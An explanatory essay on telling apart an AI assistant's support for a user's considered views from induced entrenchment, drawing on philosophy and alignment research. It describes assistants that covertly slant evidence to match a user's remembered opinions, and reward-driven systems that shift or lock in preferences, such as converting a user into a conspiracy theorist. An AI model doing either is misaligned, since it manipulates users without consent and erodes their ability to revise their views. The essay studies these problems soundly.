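# Supporting a person's considered views or entrenching them: how an AI assistant can tell the difference

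## When help in keeping a view is support and when it is harm

People consult AI assistants about diet, politics, religion and how to talk to a partner. Much of the research on how these systems influence people concerns whether a conversation with one changes someone's mind. But an assistant can also affect a person without changing their mind. It can supply reasons for a view the person already holds, leave out the reasons against it, remind them of a promise, or just agree. This may leave the person better able to live by the view, or less able to notice if it is wrong. An observer who knows only that the view has not changed cannot tell which has happened.

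### Four cases

Ana has been a vegetarian for ten years and has thought hard about why. She has asked her assistant to help her avoid meat when she is tempted. So when she writes from a restaurant that one steak would hardly matter, the assistant reminds her of her reasons.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines a case similar to Ana's, in which a lapsed vegetarian asks a personalised AI adviser whether to eat the meat that a generous host has offered. The adviser appeals to the strict vegetarian this person had hoped to become, and the person replies that they do not recognise themselves in that description. Lang gives three possible explanations. The adviser may have misread the person from the start, the person's values may really have changed, or the person may be giving in to temptation and disowning the value as an excuse. The last two can sound almost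 identical in conversation. An adviser that holds to the old values will sometimes obstruct a real change of mind, and one that accepts every new statement will sometimes support an excuse. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. Ana's assistant can tell from her advance request which of these mistakes she fears more, but not whether she has changed her mind this evening.

Ben opposes nuclear power. He mentioned this once or twice, his assistant's memory retained it, and the assistant now selects and frames evidence to match. If he asks about a planned reactor, he reads first about cost overruns and waste, and finds the comparison with deaths from coal in a subordinate clause or nowhere. Every sentence may be true. Ben never asked for this treatment and does not know that he gets it. (He may also be right about nuclear power; nothing in the case depends on his being wrong.)

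Ben's situation may involve belief offloading, which *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines as using something outside oneself to form, maintain or revise a belief. It can be unintentional, as when defaults, rankings or framing steer a person without their noticing. The paper also describes how a situation like Ben's could arise without anyone planning it. A system with memory is more likely to give answers that agree with what the user said before, and people tend to seek out information that confirms what they think. Together, these tendencies can entrench a belief. The paper is conceptual, so this mechanism is a plausible conjecture.

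Chloe asks for the best arguments for her religious faith and for replies to its critics. What she reads may be as one-sided as what Ben reads, but she asked for one side and knows it. Guingrich and colleagues contrast offloading with delegation, in which a person hands over the work of inquiry but still decides what to believe. Their example is someone who requests the arguments for and against a policy. Chloe fits this description less neatly because she requested only one side and its defence, but the decision is still hers. If she came to hold her faith mainly because the assistant kept affirming it, she would be offloading, though her requests might look the same.

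Dev says that vaccines do not cause autism, and his assistant agrees. The evidence supports them. The World Health Organization's advisory committee on vaccine safety examined the question several times between 2002 and 2012 and found no support for a causal link, according to the WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025), which covers the studies since. CIDRAP's *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* reports that the committee considered the newer evidence in November 2025, including 31 primary studies, and reached the same conclusion. The belief is still politically contested in the United States, where the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has pursued closed-door research into a link and has yet to produce evidence of one, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls* (2026).

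Dev gets *warranted agreement*, which is agreement the assistant would give on the merits, whoever had stated the view. *Sycophancy* is agreement or praise that the merits do not warrant. Dev need not have thought much about vaccines for the agreement to be warranted. He may have picked up the belief from a headline, and the assistant's agreement may well make him surer of it.

If an interviewer visited all four a year later and found that each still held their original view, the interviewer would record the same result for each.

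### The terms

Ana's vegetarianism is a *considered view*, meaning a belief, value or commitment that a person has thought about and holds for reasons they can give. The political philosopher John Rawls had an earlier, stricter version of this idea, which he called "considered judgments". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry says Rawls meant judgments that people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge rightly. These people are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose by the answer. Few everyday views would meet this standard, but considered views are like Rawls's judgments in that they stay open to revision. They can also be grossly mistaken even when a person satisfies all the conditions, so calling a view considered describes how someone holds it and leaves open whether it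 is true.

*Endorsed stability* means that a view stays the same because the person, on reflection, wants to keep it. *Induced entrenchment* means that it stays the same because an outside influence has, without the person's informed consent, made it harder to revise. Both definitions depend on why the view stays the same, so the interviewer's notes don't help distinguish them. The two can occur together. If asked, Ben might sincerely say that he has thought about nuclear power and wants to go on opposing it, while his assistant has been making that opposition harder to revise. Some stable views fit neither definition. Dev's may persist simply because he has never met a good reason to doubt it.

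A person can be influenced by others, or rely on their judgement, without their views becoming entrenched. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude. They say that neither deference nor a change in behaviour is harmful in itself. Children defer to parents, and adults sometimes choose to put themselves under another's authority. They argue that the potential for harm grows when this happens without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

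*Reflective endorsement* is a person's approval of their own view, or of the way it was shaped, after thinking it over with the relevant facts. Ben could approve of his opposition to nuclear power and still be furious about how his assistant has helped him keep it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) turn a version of reflective endorsement into a constraint on AI systems. They ask how dissatisfied a person would be with the whole course of their dealings with a system, judging by the preferences they hold at the end. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would then think that some readily available alternative would have been better, and a system is acceptable only if dissatisfaction stays within a set tolerance. But the system has had time to influence those final preferences. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to elicit the person's verdict and which parts of the history should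 count as revisable, and they acknowledge that these are moral as well as technical choices.

Having assistants challenge everybody to solve Ben's problem would invite *paternalism*, which is interfering with a person's choices or thinking for their own good without their consent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the only motive is a belief that the act will do the person good. Dworkin finds interference the hardest condition to define, though lying and imposing requirements are clear instances. An assistant that refused to help Chloe until she had read three atheists would be imposing a requirement. One that answered her in full and then added a single objection is much harder to classify. Ben has not consented to what his assistant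 does, but it is probably not paternalistic, since nothing suggests that it slants the evidence for his benefit.

### Beliefs, values and commitments

The four people are holding on to different kinds of things, and what counts as good help may depend on the kind. A factual belief is either true or false. A value concerns what matters and how much. A practical commitment is a decision about how to act that a person intends to keep.

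Sharma and colleagues distinguish three problems: inaccurate beliefs about reality, value judgements that are not authentically one's own, and actions out of line with one's values. They give the example of a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might leave the facts alone but press the person, without their noticing, into ranking economic need above the forest. Or the person might understand the facts and their own values, ask the assistant to draft a public comment because time is short, and submit a text that does not express their position. Each of these errors could as easily favour the forest as the development.

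Several writers think outsiders have more standing to correct beliefs than values. Dworkin's "weak" paternalist would restrain a man who jumps from a window believing he will float gently to the ground, but not one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. A "strong" paternalist, who holds that people's ends can themselves be mistaken, might restrain both. Kanwal and Tran draw the line in much the same place as the weak paternalist. One of their constraints forbids a system to increase the expected error in the factual beliefs that inform a person's preferences, and they exempt moral disagreement from it. They add that judgements about factual error can be uncertain too, so the constraint calls for caution where reliable evidence is thin. Dev's belief is clearly factual. Chloe's faith may include claims about what exists and what once happened, but an expert committee could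 not settle them by reviewing studies.

A person can break a commitment without changing their mind. Ana can eat the steak and still think she shouldn't have. She probably doesn't need new information at the restaurant, and an argument against vegetarianism that would interest her on a quiet Sunday may serve there as an excuse. Kanwal and Tran sort preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals to the plans and standards that make up an identity, with abstract values at the top. Ana's appetite belongs to the bottom layer and her vegetarianism to the upper ones, so "give her what she prefers" is unclear until someone specifies the layer. Ana has done so through a *meta-preference*, a preference about her own preferences. She wants her vegetarianism to override the craving.

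Most views are mixtures. Ben's opposition to nuclear power presumably includes beliefs about accidents, waste and cost, a judgment weighing risks to later generations against emissions now, and, if he campaigns, a commitment. His assistant deals only with the evidence, but it can still entrench the whole view, because he will base that judgment and any campaigning on what he believes.

### Why designers care

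Developers have to decide what to reward and what to discourage before there is a settled theory. One family of proposals penalizes a system for moving people away from a baseline, such as the view they started with. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed an early version for the software that picks items for a user's feed, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. If the baseline is Ben's starting view, he has not moved, and his assistant receives no penalty. Carroll and colleagues recognized the general difficulty and wrote that they did not want a system that actively works to keep preferences static.

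The natural remedy is to penalize an assistant for keeping people's views from changing. A crude version would penalize Ana's and Chloe's assistants for doing what Ana and Chloe asked. Dev's assistant could avoid the penalty only by casting doubt on something true.

Reading the conversations does not settle which people are being supported and which are being harmed, either. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations but measured mainly the *potential* for harm, because a person's values and later actions often do not show up in a chat. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, a small share of a very large number. Their categories do not separate false beliefs that an assistant introduced from those it reinforced.

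Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests for telling Ben's situation from the others. One test is whether the person, knowing the relevant facts, would approve of the influence on reflection. Another is how the view came to stay in place and whether the person would still revise it on meeting a good argument. Defenders of self-binding hold that people may ask in advance for help in resisting their own later wishes, and that an assistant which then resists those wishes is doing its job. A fourth test is whether the view is true or suits the person's circumstances, regardless of the person's attitudes. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) give a reason for this test. They warn that an assistant anchored to a user's past values can keep that user in values which no longer fit a changed world. One objection to any attempt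 to police entrenchment is that ordinary agreement should be left alone, and that a person who says something reasonable and hears "yes" has suffered no harm that needs a remedy.

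## Why measuring change in a person's views cannot separate the two

A measure of how far someone's views have moved would be much easier to build into a training process than any of these tests, because it requires only two measurements and a subtraction, with no theory of reasons or consent. The proposal to penalize a system for such movement goes back to a 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues on the recommender systems behind social media and video feeds. Later proposals about AI assistants use the same method and have the same main difficulty.

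### How a change-based penalty works

Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content caters to them. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement can therefore gain by shifting its users towards those tastes. Ordinary engagement metrics will not show a problem, because a system that completely replaced a user's preferences would still score well if the user kept clicking.

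To penalize this, Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *uₜ*, and each item of content as another list, *xₜ*. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the user's engagement with the item, *xₜ · uₜ*, which is high when the item suits the user. At each step, the recommender offers a selection of items, the user picks one (usually one that suits them), and their preferences shift a little.

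Nobody can look up a real person's true preferences, so the researchers tested the idea on simulated users. These users follow an economic model in which people partly choose their own tastes, balancing how much they would enjoy what they expect to see against staying close to what they like now. A recommender that shows them mostly one kind of thing therefore gives them a reason to like it. The researchers also gave the recommender an incentive to shift users' preferences, which are represented as directions on a circle. All the users start near 130 degrees, but users near 80 and 270 degrees choose less randomly, which makes them more rewarding to serve.

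The penalty then needs a reference path, meaning a way the user's preferences might have developed that designers are willing to trust. With *sₜ* for the user's preferences on that "safe" path, the distance is

*D* = Σₜ E[ *xₜ · uₜ* − *xₜ · sₜ* ]

where E is the average over chance and *xₜ* is the item the user picked under the recommender being judged. *D* is large when the items suit the person the recommender has produced much better than they would suit the person on the safe path. It is a gap in engagement, and only indirectly a gap between two sets of preferences.

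The paper tries two safe paths for a user's preferences. In the first, the user's initial preferences stay fixed. The second is the "natural" path, which the preferences would have followed without the system's influence. Ideally, this would describe a user who could survey and absorb all existing content. No such user exists, so the researchers use a recommender that offers items at random instead.

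The penalized systems maximize engagement minus a third of each distance. This quantity is proportional to the sum of engagement measured by the user's current preferences, by their initial preferences and by their natural ones. The table gives the average totals for systems that consider only the next choice ("short-sighted") and systems that plan ahead ("long-horizon").

| System | Judged by current preferences | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences | Sum |
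|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon system has the highest engagement, but the content it led users to consume had no value by the standards they started with. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 percent and sharply raised the other two scores. The penalty still worked when the researchers trained the system on a model of users learned from their past choices, without access to their true preferences (5.48, 5.61 and 4.43).

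So the method does what its designers wanted, at least in a simulation they built to include the problem. They acknowledge that real people's preferences also change through beliefs about the world, which the simulation leaves out. Oddly, the penalized long-horizon system in the last row scores higher by its users' initial preferences than by their current ones, which makes the first "distance" negative, at −0.93.

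### Two baselines and four people

The first baseline, used alone, leads to the static preferences that Carroll and colleagues warned about, so they combined it with other measures to guard against this.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) had already described the same problem in simulated agents moving around small grids. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while the agent heads for a goal square. If the agent is penalized for any change from the starting state, eaten sushi counts as damage, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it. Penalizing differences from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing stops this interference but creates a new problem. In a second grid, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that would carry it to destruction.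 Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, an intact vase counts as a deviation, so the agent collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

Both failures can occur in conversation. An assistant that keeps Ben from reading anything that might change his mind is acting like the agent that guards the sushi. An assistant with the do-nothing baseline might talk Ana out of the steak, as she asked, and then weaken her resolve until she was as likely to give in as she would have been without its help. Krakovna and colleagues remove the incentive for the second failure by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step alone. The agent is then penalized once for an effect and gains nothing by undoing it. But Ana's assistant would still be penalized for helping her in the first place.

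In an invented example, the strength of Ben's opposition to nuclear power starts at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. After a year with the assistant it is still 0.8, but without the assistant he would have read a mixture of things and drifted to 0.5. His distance from the start is |0.8 − 0.8| = 0, and his distance from the no-assistant path is |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.3.

The zero would trigger no penalty. The 0.3 is an improvement because it reflects an influence that left the view unchanged. A designer who wants to catch Ben's assistant needs something like this second baseline.

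Ana's commitment to vegetarianism also starts at 0.8. Without reminders, a year of restaurants and generous hosts would have lowered it to 0.5. With the reminders she asked for, it is still 0.8, so her two numbers are 0 and 0.3. Chloe's faith might have slipped to 0.5 if she had met the critics without the replies, and Dev might have reached 0.5 after a year of rumours about vaccines and nobody to ask. Their numbers are also 0 and 0.3. No formula that uses only these two numbers can penalize Ben's assistant without also penalizing the other three.

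Adding the distances from the two baselines does not help. Suppose an assistant could bring Ana's commitment to any level *v*, and the penalty were |*v* − 0.8| + |*v* − 0.5|. The penalty is 0.3 everywhere between 0.5 and 0.8, so it is the same whether the assistant holds her commitment steady, lets it drift, or brings it to any level in between. With squared distances, the penalty is lowest at 0.65, a level that Ana did not start with, would not have drifted to, and did not ask for.

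The second baseline might still be useful as an alarm. Carroll and colleagues suggested flagging large departures from the safe paths for investigation. They conceded that any list of safe paths will be incomplete, so the method will also penalize harmless systems. A false alarm wastes some time if a person investigates it, but using the measured departure directly in training teaches the assistant to stop reminding Ana.

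### Where the no-assistant path comes from

The 0.5 in the example was also an assumption. In practice someone has to estimate it, and the estimate depends on what would have replaced the assistant. A random selection of videos still resembles a feed, but an assistant that replies at random is not a plausible stand-in for having no assistant. Ben might have used a search engine or another assistant, or asked his friends. If his friends campaign against nuclear power, his no-assistant path might have risen to 0.9. He would then be only 0.1 away from it, and the assistant that slants his evidence would appear to have moderated his view slightly.

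The starting point is uncertain too. If a company introduces the penalty after Ben has used the assistant for a year, the assistant may already have helped shape his "initial" view. Carroll and colleagues recognized this problem for recommenders and proposed estimating a user's original preferences from their later behaviour, then simulating how those preferences would have developed under a different system. That requires a good model of how the user changes, and for opinions about nuclear power, the model would have to account for whatever the user was reading elsewhere.

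Kanwal and Tran also use a baseline, but they let it depend on the setting. For a teaching system, they suggest, the right baseline may be a human tutor. They cap the gap between the person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline, both at each step and in total. On the invented numbers, if the no-assistant path falls in a straight line over twelve months, Ben's monthly gaps run from 0.025 to 0.3 and total 1.95. Ana's gaps also total 1.95. A cap of 2 on the total would therefore allow both assistants, and a cap of 1 would rule out both.

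Kanwal and Tran also accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's course already contains serious harm, such as addiction, discrimination or violence. Someone who would have relapsed without help ends up far from where they would have been without the assistant because the help worked.

### When the preferences doing the judging can change

Any version of the penalty requires choosing whose preferences to judge a system by, such as those of the person's earlier self, their present self or a self who never used the system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this choice. The usual mathematical model of a decision-making system has a set of situations, a set of actions, rules for what each action leads to, and one fixed reward function that scores the results. The paper's model adds the person's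 cognitive state, which includes beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they evaluate things. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the person's cognitive state. The same action can then be good by one of a person's reward functions and terrible by another.

Their main example is a man whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Before he is influenced, he gives the system 10 points for each step at which it leaves him alone and −100 for a step at which it shows him the content. Once influenced, he gives it 100 points for each step at which it shows him more and −100 for stopping. Suppose the system maximizes the total points he gives it. Over two steps, influencing him earns −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, influencing him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns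 30. Over three or more steps, then, the system earns the most by converting him, and he will be pleased that it did.

Judging everything by the man's original preferences fixes this if he starts in his natural state, because the system gains nothing by winning the approval of a later self whose opinion doesn't count. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by this standard is to keep him one, and to draw him back in against his current wishes if he comes out of it. Carroll and colleagues use the term *reward lock-in* for cases like this, where a system keeps a person unnaturally attached to one way of evaluating things. Asking him again from time to time may not release him, because while he is a conspiracy theorist he will probably say he wants to remain one.

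The paper's example of a therapy chatbot is closer to ordinary use. Developers learn a user's preferences at the outset, including his approval of some unhealthy patterns of thought, and train the chatbot to satisfy those preferences over many conversations. The chatbot is likely to encourage those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them and even if nobody intended to keep him unwell.

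Lock-in can also work by denying a person the experience that would have changed them. In another example, a human and a robot cook together, and the human at first enjoys only delivering finished dishes. Handling an onion would make the human start to like handling onions. A robot that optimizes the original preference has a reason to block the way to the pot, even when adding the onion would improve the team's score. The human's taste then stays the same because the human never has an experience that could change it. Roughly the same thing happens to Ben when he never sees the comparison with deaths from coal.

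Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned system should maximize. The third column below shows what a system maximizing each one would do in the conspiracy example, over a long enough run.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | The conspiracy example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him | Pays the system to make people easier to please |
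| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Ignores what earlier selves thought of the change |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no departure from the natural path allowed | Leaves him alone | May permit little except inaction |
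| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone, or continues if he is already converted | Less capable, and some harmful influence pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | May permit nothing except inaction |

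The initial and natural-shifts notions correspond to the two baselines, and each fails one of the two people. Under the natural-shifts notion, the judge is the self each person would have drifted into. The Ben who would have drifted to 0.5 is best served by a fairer mix of evidence, but the corresponding Ana has mostly given up on vegetarianism and would prefer the steak. Under the initial notion, the judge is the self each person started with, so Ana gets her reminders, but Ben gets another year of evidence about cost overruns.

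ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is the most cautious of the eight. Under this rule, a system is acceptable only if every version of the person who could result would rate it at least as highly as a system that did nothing, and the chosen policy must be one that no other acceptable policy beats. The rule would forbid slanting Ben's evidence if the Ben who had softened objected. But it would also stop Ana's assistant from reminding her if the Ana who wants steak objected, and a Chloe who had lost her faith could block the arguments Chloe asked for. Kanwal and Tran complain that the rule would often recommend inaction in real settings. The researchers who proposed it largely agree, and add that if no action passes, designers might reflect on whether to build the system at all.

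"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight notions of alignment for people whose preferences can change, and finds that each either allows influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be practical. The comparison assumes complete knowledge of every reward function a person could have and of how the person moves between them, so better measurement would not remove the difficulty.

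### Removing the incentive to influence people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead propose removing the system's motive for influencing a person's views. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers cannot easily specify a goal for it and deliberate pressure can easily do harm there, and they suggest political beliefs as an example. Their method scores each action as if the delicate part had followed a default path, so the system gains nothing by changing it. In their illustration, an agent is hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. If the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent goes the long way round, though it will take the short route if the person falls in by accident. The method does not try to hold the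 delicate part constant, which is an advantage over penalizing distance from its starting state. An assistant built this way would have no reason to keep Ben opposed to nuclear power.

The assistant could keep Ben opposed anyway. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop the drift. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. An accurate one causes more because it shows people the same topics more often. Ben's assistant may only be predicting, correctly, which facts he will find relevant. The method guarantees safety only where actions taken without the incentive seldom do harm, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability and admit is hard to prove. They think political preferences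 may be stable because such preferences already withstand competing pressures. That reason applies less to someone who gets most of his evidence from one assistant that remembers what he thinks.

### The same numbers with opposite verdicts

Carroll and colleagues argue that a cleverer formula would not recognize the bad cases either. They keep every number in the conspiracy example and change the story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Many people who think the system should leave the man alone will think the trainer should nudge Diana. But a formula that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so it either leaves Diana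 on the couch or turns the man into a conspiracy theorist.

The verdict on Diana is disputable, and the paper raises the possibility that nudging her is paternalistic. But the argument requires only that the right answers in the two stories could differ.

A modeller can object that the formula fails because the model leaves out morally relevant facts, and that the model should include them. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this, but reply that eliciting all such facts from people would be very hard, and that a general-purpose system needs one rule for countless situations its designers never listed. The objection seems right, but accepting it means no longer relying on measured change alone. Ana, unlike Ben, asked for the influence and knows about it, and more frequent or more precise measurements of their views would not reveal that. The 2024 model has no direct way to represent whether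 a person wants to be influenced in a certain way, and Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such meta-preferences.

Some later work studies whole populations rather than single users. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, for example, examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers which judgements an AI system should follow when an individual's moral judgements shift over time. The system should take the change into account if the later judgements reflect better-formed preferences, but there is a case for ignoring it if people have stopped deliberating over all the information in front of them. Different technical methods for handling changing preferences suit different kinds of change, so here too a designer has to know what is causing the change before choosing a method.

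## The view that the person's own endorsement decides

Many philosophers and some AI researchers think that helping a person keep a view is respectful when the person, on reflection, approves of keeping it. If someone asked Ana whether she wanted the reminders to continue, she would say yes and know what she was agreeing to. Nobody has asked Ben about the way his assistant selects his evidence. For these philosophers and researchers, this difference is the one that matters, and measuring how far Ana's and Ben's views have moved will not reveal it.

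This view has a lot in its favor. Anyone who sets out to protect people from entrenchment has to decide which views need loosening, and may use a standard that the people who hold those views reject. If the standard is their own approval, an assistant can help Chloe defend her faith without deciding whether it is true, and can help an atheist on the same terms. The view also allows for the outside causes that everyone's convictions have. Chloe may have got her faith from her parents, and Ana may have become a vegetarian because of a film. If an outside cause were enough to discredit a conviction, few convictions would be credible.

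### Wanting to be moved by a desire

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt supplied much of the vocabulary for this view. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971), he calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or not have some desire a second-order desire. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better, but who doesn't want to take the drug. Frankfurt is more interested in second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

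His main examples are drug addicts who all have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving and fights it. When he takes the drug anyway, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own made him take it. The "wanton" addict may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade.

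At the restaurant, Ana wants the steak and also wants to abstain. She wants the wish to abstain to be the one she acts on. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and on his account it makes that wish more truly her own. She has therefore already taken a side in the conflict her assistant is joining.

Ben is more like the willing addict. He opposes nuclear power, wants that opposition to guide what he does, and would be annoyed to find it weakening. In a footnote, Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom somebody else has deliberately addicted. He thinks the addict and that person may both be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. By the same reasoning, Ben's opposition can be his own even if his assistant has sustained it, and the people who built the assistant may still bear some responsibility.

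Frankfurt adds that the willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whether he wanted it to or not. The philosopher Scanlon says it is only a coincidence that this addict acts on a desire he wants to act on. Similarly, Ben's approval of his view makes no difference to what his assistant does. If he came to wish that he were more open-minded about nuclear power, the assistant would keep selecting evidence as before, because he doesn't know there is anything to switch off. Ana, by contrast, could cancel her reminders if she changed her mind on a quiet Sunday. A defender of endorsement can therefore require that the person's approval help sustain the influence, rather than merely accompany it.

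### Caring about something, and being unable to stop

In lectures in 2004, Frankfurt put more weight on how desires hold together over time. Frankfurt (2005) says in *Taking Ourselves Seriously* that to care about something is to want it and also to want to go on wanting it. People who care about something feel it as a lapse if they neglect the desire, and they try to renew it if it fades. Someone with an idle urge to flick away a crumb would not mind losing the urge. Ana's arrangement with her assistant fits this description of caring closely. She may still be hungry, but she is *wholehearted*, in Frankfurt's sense, if nothing in her opposes the commitment at any higher level.

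This gives Frankfurt a reason to deny that a view is defective just because it is hard to give up. "Rationality does not permit us to be open-minded and judicious about everything," he writes. If someone had to weigh up whether to destroy the world to save a finger from a scratch, something would be wrong with them even if they decided against it. He uses "love" for commitments that people cannot help having and cannot help wanting to have. People can love a tradition or an ideal in this sense, as well as a person. Addictions may be just as hard to shake, but people submit to them unwillingly. So if Chloe could not bring herself to abandon her faith, that alone would not show that anything had gone wrong.

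Frankfurt also thinks that the origin of a commitment does not settle whose it is. He argues that people become responsible for their characters by identifying with some of their dispositions, whatever produced them. He is replying to Aristotle, who held that people are responsible for their characters partly because their own choices helped to form them. For Frankfurt, a wholehearted will is no less free if it results from blind chance or from causes outside the person's control.

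Frankfurt can still criticise Ben's assistant, because he does not think that wholehearted people are infallible. They may misunderstand what they love, or fail to notice that two things they love conflict, and they find this out by learning more. He also allows that something can be important to people who have never heard of it. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks because the Greeks cared about health. If Ben opposes nuclear power because he cares about human life, the comparison with deaths from coal is important to him in the same way, and his assistant is hiding it. Ben could accept this criticism without giving up any of his values.

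The criticism works only if Ben has some deeper concern that the missing facts bear on. If he loved the anti-nuclear movement for its own sake, the facts might change nothing. Frankfurt thinks that once people have learned all they can about themselves and about what they care about, they have nothing else to get right.

He also requires little for identification. Accepting one's own thoughts and desires is the default, he says, and so effortless that people usually don't notice it. Even weary resignation can count as acceptance. Dev's belief can therefore pass even if he has never thought much about it, but so can almost any view that doesn't trouble the person who holds it, including Ben's.

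### Capacities and policies

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin treats autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them, or try to change them, in light of higher-order preferences and values. People can be autonomous without having used this capacity on every preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, some writers follow Dworkin in applying the word mainly to a person's life as a whole, but people can also be autonomous with respect to one trait or motive and not another. Many addicted smokers, for instance, are autonomous people in general, even if they are not autonomous with respect to smoking.

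Ana has plainly used her capacity. Ben is presumably autonomous too, and nothing has damaged his ability to reflect, but his reflection depends on what his assistant tells him. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* gives a similar definition, which includes the capacity to revise one's values if one judges that there is reason to. Ben can do that, but he is unlikely to judge that there is a reason if his assistant mentions the reasons only in a subordinate clause. Dworkin also requires that other people's influence not undermine a person's critical faculties, so his account is partly about how a person came to hold a view.

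The philosopher Michael Bratman looks instead at the policies people live by. A *self-governing policy* is a policy about what to treat as a reason when deciding what to do, and how much weight to give it. Ana may have a policy of giving the taste of meat no weight, or of giving it some weight but less than the animals' suffering. The difference affects how an assistant should talk to her, since "you'd enjoy it, but remember the animals" suits the second policy but slightly misdescribes the first.

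According to De Mello Ribeiro's *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance* (2022), such policies matter to Bratman because they sustain a person's agency over time. Without one, Ana would have to settle the question again every time she read a menu. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman arrives at "a modest plan conservatism", roughly a presumption in favour of sticking to a plan one has already made. Ana can therefore order the risotto without first proving again that she ought to.

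Ben's assistant can also be at fault on Bratman's account, depending on Ben's policies. If he has a policy of hearing both sides on public questions, the assistant is keeping him from following it, even though he approves of the opinion that results. If he has no policy on the matter, he has little to complain about on this account. Most people have probably never considered what policy they want an assistant to follow when it chooses evidence for them.

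### Preferences about how preferences change

An AI system has to find out what a person's policies or higher-order desires are before it can respect them. Recommender systems mostly learn from behaviour, which may show that a person watches something but not whether they are glad to be someone who watches it. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a system needs this information to distinguish welcome influence from manipulation. They say that causal analysis alone is not enough, and they criticize methods that penalize "unnatural" preference shifts, or that remove a system's incentive to cause shifts, because some users welcome the way content changes them.

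Their simplest tool is a table that combines what people like with how they feel about liking it.

| Attitude to the preference | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having the preference | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Dislikes having the preference | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Someone who enjoys a film and wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure. Someone who dislikes exercise and dislikes that about themselves has a guilty hatred. Ana's taste for steak is a guilty pleasure, and an assistant that had only her liking for steak to go on would serve her badly. The table separates that craving from her commitment. Ben dislikes nuclear power and is glad that he does, so his attitude is a righteous hatred. His attitude would be in the same cell if he had reached it by reading widely for ten years, so the table cannot show whether his opposition is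 well informed.

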